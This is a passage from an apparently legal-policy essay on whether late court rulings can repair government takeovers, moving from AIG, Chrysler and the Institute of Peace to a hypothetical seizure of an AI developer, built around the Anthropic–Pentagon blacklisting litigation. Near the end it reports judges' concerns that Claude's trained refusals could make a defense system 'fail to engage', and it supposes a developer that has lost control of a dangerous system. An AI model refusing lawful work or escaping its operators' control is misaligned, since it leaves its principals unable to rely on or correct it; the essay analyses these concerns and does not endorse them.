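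Overturning a conviction may be the most complete remedy in these cases, because a conviction is a legal record and a court can erase all of it. But no order could change how employers had treated Korematsu while his conviction stood.

### The government's stake in AIG

Courts can sometimes compensate owners for losing control of a business. In May 1943 the US government seized most of the country's coal mines to end a strike, and the Pewee Coal Company later sued for its losses. In 1951 the Supreme Court awarded it $2,241.46, covering only the losses caused by a wage ruling the government had made it follow. The company had its mine back by then, and the seizure had changed little about how the mine ran. A takeover that changes who owns a company is much harder to value or reverse.

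In September 2008, the housing collapse left American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, unable to pay what it owed. According to the appeals court opinion in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost, 2017), the company's estimate of the cash it needed rose from at most $18 billion on a Friday to more than $75 billion over the weekend. On Tuesday, September 16, the Federal Reserve offered an $85 billion loan under a law for "unusual and exigent circumstances." In return, the government would take 79.9 percent of the company, and the treasury secretary required AIG to replace its chief executive. The directors accepted that day, with one vote against, because the alternative was bankruptcy.

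The stake began as preferred stock, which the government needed to convert into ordinary shares before it could easily sell. AIG did not have enough unissued shares, and in June 2009 its ordinary shareholders refused to authorize more. But they approved a plan to merge every twenty shares into one, which the company said would keep the stock exchange from delisting it. The plan cut the number of shares in public hands from about three billion to 150 million but left the authorized total at five billion, which left more than enough unissued shares for the government's conversion. In 2011 the government converted its stake, and by December 2012 it had sold everything for a gain of at least $17.6 billion. AIG also repaid the loan, with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees.

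Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, had sued in November 2011, while the sales were under way. It filed in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and generally cannot order the government to stop an action. After a 37-day trial, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled in June 2015 that the takeover was an illegal exaction, meaning that officials had taken money or property without legal authority. He wrote that nothing in federal law "would permit a Federal Reserve Bank to take over a private corporation."

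Wheeler then awarded the shareholders nothing. The government is supposed to return property it takes unlawfully, but other investors now owned the shares. Wheeler therefore applied the rule for compensation, which is based on what the owner lost, regardless of what the government gained. He found that without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and the old shares would have been worthless. He admitted that it was troubling for the government to escape damages after plainly breaking the law.

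A Harvard Law Review comment on the ruling, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, suggested that this part might not survive an appeal. A week after Wheeler ruled, the Supreme Court decided a case about raisin growers whom the government had required to set aside part of their crop. The Court held that the growers were owed the market value of the raisins, and refused to subtract the benefit they supposedly got from higher prices. Starr could argue that it was owed the market value of the stock, whatever might have happened without the loan.

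The argument for zero damages is still strong. Shareholders who would have lost everything in September 2008 ended up with a fifth of a surviving company. A rule that ignored this would have made taxpayers pay investors for being rescued. But Wheeler's approach is awkward because the worse the emergency, the less the victims can show they lost, and the more the government can take without paying.

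The appeals court did not decide that question. Prost held in May 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, because issuing new shares had diluted every shareholder equally. Starr thought this was no different from seizing four of every five shares it owned, but Prost distinguished creating new stock from taking someone's existing stock. Only AIG could sue, and its directors, most of whom had joined the board after the rescue, had decided in 2013 not to. The court threw out Wheeler's finding of illegality along with the rest of his ruling on the stake, and in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

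Nine years after the rescue, no judgment stood on whether the government could lawfully demand control of a company in return for an emergency loan. Congress had done more than the courts by passing a 2010 law that limited such loans to programs open to many borrowers.

The rule that stopped Starr was standing, which requires people to sue over their own injuries. The rule normally makes sense, since a company with thousands of shareholders cannot let each of them decide when it goes to court. It works badly when the government is accused of taking over the company, because the people who decide whether the company sues may owe their positions to the takeover.

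### Chrysler's ten days

The carmaker Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on April 30, 2009. The government had arranged and financed a plan for it to sell its good assets to a new company led by the Italian carmaker Fiat. Lenders with first claim on the old company would get 29 cents on the dollar, while a health fund for union retirees, whose claim ranked lower, would get 55 percent of the new company. Pension funds for Indiana's teachers and state police, which owned about $42 million of the $6.9 billion debt, objected. They also argued that Congress had approved the rescue money for banks and other financial institutions, not for carmakers.

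The bankruptcy judge approved the sale on May 31. An appeals court upheld it on June 5 and gave the funds until the following Monday to go to the Supreme Court. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg delayed the sale for a day. On June 9 the full Court let the sale go ahead without ruling on whether it was lawful, and the companies completed it the next morning.

The pension funds continued their challenge, but by then they could win little. Under bankruptcy law, a buyer who acted in good faith keeps the property even if the approval of the sale is overturned, unless a court had put the sale on hold first. The rule exists because nobody would buy from a bankrupt company if an appeal could undo the purchase years later. In December the justices vacated the appeals court's ruling and had the case dismissed as moot, as they had with Montgomery Ward's, leaving the legal question about the rescue money unanswered.

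Chrysler also dropped 789 of its dealers that June. Some sued the government, claiming that it had forced the closures as a condition of its aid. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that they had to show their franchises would have been worth something if Chrysler had got no help, and they lost at trial in 2019. Like Starr, they had to prove what would have happened if the government had not stepped in.

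### The Institute of Peace

Congress created the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit that works to prevent and settle wars abroad. Its board has three government officials and twelve members whom the president appoints but cannot legally remove at will. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the institute cut to the legal minimum. The case is the best recent test of whether a court can undo the takeover of an organization, although Trump did not call this an emergency. On March 14 he dismissed the appointed members, and the three remaining officials replaced the institute's president. On March 17 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, entered the headquarters with police and expelled its leaders.

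Five board members sued the next day and asked for a restraining order. Judge Beryl Howell refused on March 19, although the treatment of the staff troubled her deeply. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* reproduces her order, which describes much the same problem that Starr had faced. The lawyers could speak for the institute only if the president had removed their clients unlawfully, so they could not rely on harm to the institute until they had shown that they would probably win. She could not tell from two days of argument whether they would.

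In the following weeks the new leaders dismissed most of the staff of about 400 and transferred the headquarters, which the institute owned, to the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. On May 19, nine weeks after the takeover, Howell ruled for the board members. She declared everything the new leaders had done "null and void," ordered the board's return, and reversed the transfer of the building. On paper, this was the fullest remedy in any of these cases.

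The district court's judgment lasted until June 27, when the D.C. Circuit suspended it in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025). The three judges thought the president probably had a right to control the institute because it exercised executive power, such as by trying to broker ceasefires abroad. They also wrote that losing control of the institute during the appeal would harm the president irreparably, and that this harm outweighed a wrongly removed board member's loss. In July the administration fired most of the staff a second time.

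The board has since failed to reverse this. The full D.C. Circuit declined to step in on July 24, 2025. In September the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the president's power to fire members of independent agencies. The board members warned that the delay endangered the institute's assets, but on November 26 the court found that circumstances had not changed enough to justify lifting even part of the stay. By April 2026 a federal design review by the Commission of Fine Arts, *CFA 16/APR/26-ll* (2026), listed the building as the Donald J. Trump Institute of Peace and the General Services Administration as its owner.

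The plaintiffs have since won one order, on September 30, 2026, when the appeals court temporarily barred the administration from putting Trump's name on the building itself. Former employees had warned that this was about to happen, according to The New Republic's *Trump Denied Another Chance to Carve Name Into Something*. The court was due to take the matter up again in November. The order leaves the question of who runs the institute where it was in June 2025.

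If the board members eventually win, a judge can give them back their titles and probably the building. Restoring the organization would be harder. Its staff have had to find other work. It had an office in Kabul, and the Philippine government had asked it to help discreetly with a ceasefire. Work like that depends on foreigners trusting particular people, and a court in Washington cannot order foreigners to trust them again.

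### Where repair stops

A late ruling can fully repair a harm when the government still has what it took, or an exact equivalent, and the right person can claim it. Refunding tariffs to importers, erasing a conviction, and ending a sentence not yet served, as the Supreme Court did for Duncan, all come close. Even then, the remedy may not reach everyone who was harmed, as the tariff refunds did not reach shoppers who had paid higher prices.

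A court or Congress can partly make up for lost time and forced sales with money, but victims usually have to wait for it, and some die first. The payments also tend to be low. Immunity and time limits shut out many claims, and missing records weaken others.

A late ruling can refund money but cannot repair a death such as Surratt's, and the loss of control over an organization is often closer to the death than to the refund. A court can return an office, or a block of shares that nobody has sold, but it cannot take back the decisions someone else made while in control, because other people have acted on them. Investors bought AIG's stock, Fiat built cars in Chrysler's plants, and the institute's employees took other jobs. Undoing everything would harm people who did nothing wrong, so the law sometimes forbids it.

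The tariff and institute cases also suggest a weakness in how judges decide on stays. The government could fairly say that it would repay importers, so letting collection continue did limited damage. That reasoning fails for an organization that is losing its staff and its building. When the judges in the institute's case considered irreparable harm, they compared the president's loss of authority with the board members' loss of their jobs. They gave no weight to what would be left of the institute if the board won.

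## If the government took control of an AI developer

The U.S. government has never taken over a company that develops advanced AI, but it has bought shares in many other firms. In August 2025 it became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, acquiring 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent, for $8.9 billion, much of which was grant money it had already promised the company. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026) reports that the government now has stakes in 40 companies. It calls these purchases bids for control, because the government is not rescuing failing firms, as it did in past bailouts, and has no plan for getting out.

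The government may soon own part of an AI developer too. On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported early talks about a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The stake is worth about $42.6 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). The shares would go into a fund modeled on the one that invests Alaska's oil money. Other AI companies would contribute similar stakes, though it is unclear whether they support the idea. The idea goes back to a 2025 proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. The plan might need an act of Congress. It would give the public a share of OpenAI's profits, but a 5 percent stake would not let the government run the company.

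The government can also restrict developers without owning them. Until June 30, 2026, it applied export controls to the most advanced models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few government-approved partners.

A takeover would go much further, giving the government, or someone it chooses, the power to direct a company's staff, systems and decisions. We can only guess how quickly courts would respond, but a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some idea.

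### The blacklisting of Anthropic

In this dispute, the government blacklisted Anthropic by telling agencies and contractors to stop using its products, but did not try to run the company. The military had been using Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

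On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He also might use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defense, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threat to use the Act is the closest the government has come to commandeering an AI developer.

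On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Agencies cut off Claude within hours, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon issued its formal decisions on March 3 under two different laws. Challenges under one of those laws go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one there and one in San Francisco.

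Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 against Trump's and Hegseth's directives and one of the two formal designations. She delayed it for a week, so it took effect on April 2. The next day the agency that runs much of the government's purchasing restored access to Claude, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

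On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges of the D.C. Circuit in Washington refused the company's request to suspend the other designation. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not predict who would win. They based their decision on the harms to each side, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly and heard argument on May 19.

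Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it, had denied it a chance to respond first and had misused the law on supply-chain risks. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. The day after the department finalized the designation, a Pentagon official had also told the company that a deal was very close.

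On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product the government buys. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives do not matter. The law in Lin's case requires an "adversary," so the courts could interpret the two laws differently without contradicting each other, but they also disagreed on the facts. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the ruling would let the Pentagon threaten any contractor that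 refused its terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contractors' military work. The government "only had to win once," according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's advice to contractors.

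### Seven months and the next model

The appeals ruling came 210 days after Trump's directive. That is quick compared with earlier emergencies, including Milligan's, but AI developers can release new models in that time. According to its own announcements, Anthropic gave a few organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. It launched two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. On November 9 it replaced them with 5.2 versions, while its request for a rehearing was still pending.

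Anyone who had taken control of Anthropic on February 27 would have decided who could use Mythos, and with what safeguards, months before any court gave a final ruling. By the time the appeals court ruled, the company's best model was one it had not yet announced when the dispute began.

A takeover case could also go more slowly than this one. Anthropic still had its own directors, its own money and a large law firm, and it sued ten days after the directive. It also did not ask for much, and its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes at the start that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors. A company resisting a takeover would be asking a judge to remove the government from its offices and computers.

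On the other hand, a takeover is more drastic, so judges might move faster, as they did when Truman seized the steel mills.

### What a court could give back

Suppose officials declare an emergency, replace a developer's directors and take charge of its computers. Anthropic waited about a month for its first court order to take effect, and the challenge to Trump's tariffs suggests that a year is a fairly hopeful estimate for a final ruling. What a judge could restore after a month or a year varies greatly from one part of the company to another.

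The directors and officers would be the easiest to put back. After a month, a judge could reinstate them and cancel what their replacements had done, as Judge Howell tried to do for the Institute of Peace after nine weeks. After a year, a judge could still reinstate them, but would probably leave in place most of the contracts and share sales their replacements had made.

Replacing the directors would also endanger the lawsuit, since a new board could decline to sue, as AIG's did. The ousted directors might then have to sue in their own names over the loss of their jobs, while the new board told the judge that the company had no complaint.

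Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Copying them is irreversible, because no later court order or compensation can remove the effects. Most of the damage would be done on the first day. After a month, a judge could order officials to delete their copies and swear that they had done so, but the company would have to take their word for it. After a year, the copies might be on the systems of several agencies and contractors, which would make the order harder to carry out.

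Officials might also give the company back before an appeal was over and ask the court to dismiss the case as moot, as happened with the undersea cables in 1919. If they had kept a copy of the weights, the company could argue that the case wasn't moot because a judge could still order them to delete the copy.

How much the copying matters depends on what the government does with the weights. An unused copy may not harm the company, but the company would find it difficult to check whether the government was using it. Lin found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, the version made for national security work, and has no technical means of enforcing its contract terms there.

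If a court restored the old directors after a month, they could probably rehire most of the people the new managers had dismissed. After a year, many would be working for competitors, and no judge can order them to return. Some staff would also have resigned in protest. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor of both, so at least some AI researchers feel strongly about how the government uses their work. If the government kept everyone on and left them alone, as Truman did at the steel mills, the company would lose far fewer people.

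The government could also classify the developer's research, restricting it to people with security clearances. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company could support classified projects. If clearing the rest of a developer's staff took nearly that long, classification could lock many of them out until after the lawsuit ended. A judge who found the takeover unlawful after a month might be able to restore employees' access to files they could read before the takeover. But after a year, new research would be mixed with military and intelligence information, and judges seldom overrule officials about what has to stay secret. Employees who had worked on that research might be unable to use what they had learned, even at the restored company. Secrecy would also slow the case, because the company's lawyers would need permission to read the evidence.

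Further training is easier to reverse, at least technically. If someone saved the weights on the day of the takeover, the company could go back to that model. It would have lost little after a month, but after a year its competitors would probably have passed that model, and it would have missed a year of its own experiments. The judge would also have to decide who owned any newer model that officials had built from the old one with public money. I don't know of a case that settles this.

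A court would find it much harder to undo what people had done with the model before the ruling. Anthropic's two restrictions concerned surveillance and weapons. A judge could order an agency to destroy the records it had collected with Claude's help, but the order would work better after a month than after a year, when other agencies would have acted on the records. No order could reverse a military strike, even after a month.

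After the government blacklisted Anthropic, and before a court issued an injunction, more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its revenue from defense-related clients by at least half and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Federal access to Claude came back within days of the injunction, so a court that ruled after a month could probably save most customers. After a year, many would have rebuilt their software around another company's model and would have little reason to switch again.

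That estimate comes from the company, and some evidence counts against it. Anthropic's chief executive told staff that Claude rose to second place in Apple's app store after the quarrel became public. The National Law Review reports that the appeals judges doubted the label had done much damage, since the company's value had reportedly passed $900 billion. Customers might have admired Anthropic for defying the Pentagon, but they would have less reason to admire a company that the Pentagon was running. Foreign customers in particular might not trust it with their data, even after a court had returned the company to its owners.

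### Deciding before anyone knows who is right

If so much is hard to restore, the most important ruling may be the one a judge makes in the first days, when nobody knows whether the takeover is lawful. The judge could make either of two mistakes. One is to let an unlawful takeover go ahead, and the other is to block a lawful one. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner, deciding a dispute between two medical supply companies, put the choice as a formula. Let P be the chance that the challenger will eventually win. The judge should block the measure if

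P × (the challenger's irreparable harm) > (1 − P) × (the government's irreparable harm).

In Posner's case the other side was a company. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing to block the measure, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly blocking it. Only irreparable harm counts, because a court can remedy the rest at the end of the case. Equivalently, the court should block the measure if P is larger than the government's harm divided by the sum of the two harms. If the government has four times as much to lose as the challenger, the challenger needs a better than 80 percent chance of winning.

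Judges rarely calculate like this, and the usual legal test is stricter than the formula in one respect. It requires the challenger to show that it will probably win, and in April the D.C. Circuit asked for a "strong showing" of this. A challenger with a weak case therefore usually can't get protection, even if its potential loss is large enough to justify it under the formula.

The judges in Washington declined to estimate Anthropic's chances of winning, which in effect set P at one half. The formula then depends only on which harm is larger, and the judges thought the military's plainly was. If they had given Anthropic a 70 percent chance, it would have needed to show only three-sevenths as much harm as the government. They might still have refused, given how they described the two harms, but the decision would have been closer.

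Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government seizes an AI developer, claiming that foreign spies are about to steal its newest model. The judge thinks the company has a 60 percent chance of winning its case, mostly because Congress has passed no law authorizing the seizure. Allowing the seizure would do the company 50 units of irreparable harm. Blocking it would do the government 100 units of harm, since nobody can get a stolen model back. The expected harm is 0.6 × 50 = 30 if the judge allows the seizure and 0.4 × 100 = 40 if the judge blocks it. The judge should therefore allow the seizure, even though it is probably unlawful.

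### Standstill orders

The judge in this example could take a middle course between allowing the takeover and blocking all government action by issuing a standstill order, which freezes the situation while the court decides. For an AI developer, the order might leave the directors and staff in place and forbid anyone to copy the weights off the company's own machines. Government inspectors could meanwhile examine the site's security, monitor who had access and test the model there. The order would also have to bar the company from deleting records, releasing the model or moving it abroad.

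Suppose that under such an order the company would still lose 10 units if it was in the right, because inspectors would see its trade secrets and it would have to postpone its next release. If the government was in the right, the government would lose 20, because it could not protect the model as well as if it were in charge.

| What the judge does | Company's loss, if the takeover was unlawful | Government's loss, if the takeover was lawful | Expected loss |
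|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the takeover proceed | 50 | 0 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |
| Blocks it completely | 0 | 100 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| Orders a standstill | 10 | 20 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 |

Posner's formula gives the same answer. Compared with letting the takeover proceed, the standstill reduces the company's harm by 40 and increases the government's by 20. Since 0.6 × 40 = 24 is more than 0.4 × 20 = 8, the judge should grant it.

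With these numbers, the standstill is the best of the three choices whenever P is between one-third and about 89 percent. I think this wide range is the main argument for it, because a standstill order is a reasonable choice even if the judge's estimate of P is quite wrong. The judge would have only days to make that estimate, and the legality of taking over an AI developer would be a new question, as the supply-chain questions were in April.

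Courts have issued such orders before, as when the Supreme Court temporarily barred raising steelworkers' wages in 1952. The San Francisco court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) is the closest example in the Anthropic dispute. In it, Judge Lin restored the situation as it stood on February 27, left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means, and required the government to report on its compliance by April 6. When she gave final judgment in August, the government had obeyed the order for five months and could not point to any harm from doing so.

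That is encouraging, but Lin only had to tell agencies to stop doing something. A standstill at a working AI developer would need constant supervision, because someone would have to decide whether an inspector could run a particular test or whether a software update counted as a new release. The judge would probably need to appoint a technical expert with a security clearance, and finding one whom both sides trusted could take longer than the government would wait. Inspection can also do harm, because people who have seen how a company trains its models cannot forget it.

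### When delay is the greater danger

The strongest argument for letting the government act is that the emergency might be real. If spies were copying the weights that night, an order to inspect the building would be useless. In the example, the government's loss under a standstill might then be 90 instead of 20, which would raise the expected loss from the standstill to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 42. That is more than the 30 from the takeover, so the judge should let the takeover go ahead. The same would be true if the developer had lost control of a dangerous system and its own managers were refusing to shut it down.

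The appeals judges had a version of this worry about Claude while the country was at war in Iran. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" because Anthropic had trained its model to refuse. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank that supported the government in court, Thayer (2026) accepted Lin's point that judges may review claims about national security, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. On this view, elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, and a company that disagrees can decline the work.

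These concerns justify the Pentagon in buying from another company, which Anthropic never disputed. They are weaker grounds for seizing a company. If a judge cannot predict what a model will do because it is a black box, the officials who want to control it may not be able to predict it much better. The government also has other ways to reduce a danger while a court considers the case. It delayed the release of Anthropic's models in June without interfering in the company's management, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The more such tools the government has, the less it loses if a judge stops a takeover for a few weeks.

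A judge would still depend largely on officials to estimate the danger. In the San Francisco case, a Pentagon official warned in a March 17 statement that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later, the official made a second statement that dropped this claim and described only the risk from future updates. A judge who had relied on the first statement alone would have overestimated the government's potential loss. Asking for evidence within days, in a closed hearing if necessary, may help more than refining the formula.

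### Whether paying the owners is enough

Some people doubt that a takeover would do much irreparable harm, because the government could pay for the company. The judges in April described Anthropic's interests as primarily financial and counted its losses as irreparable only because it could not recover them from the government afterward. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so the owners of a seized developer could have a better claim to be paid than a blacklisted company has, and a judge might see less reason to step in early.

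Anthropic would also be easier to value than it used to be. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so a court could start from the market price on the day before the seizure. For shareholders who care only about money, the argument for paying later is fairly strong. But Congress might balk at the cost, since OpenAI alone was worth $852 billion in March. The government could also argue, as it did over AIG, that the shares would have been worth little without its help.

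Money would not help the customers who had relied on the company, or the employees whose work the government had classified. It would do even less for someone whom officials had watched with a model its makers had refused to supply for surveillance. People rarely learn that an agency has been watching them, and a lawsuit over the ownership of the company would not tell them. Defenders of the takeover can answer that such a person has no claim if the surveillance was lawful and can sue if it was not, but people who don't know they were watched are unlikely to sue.
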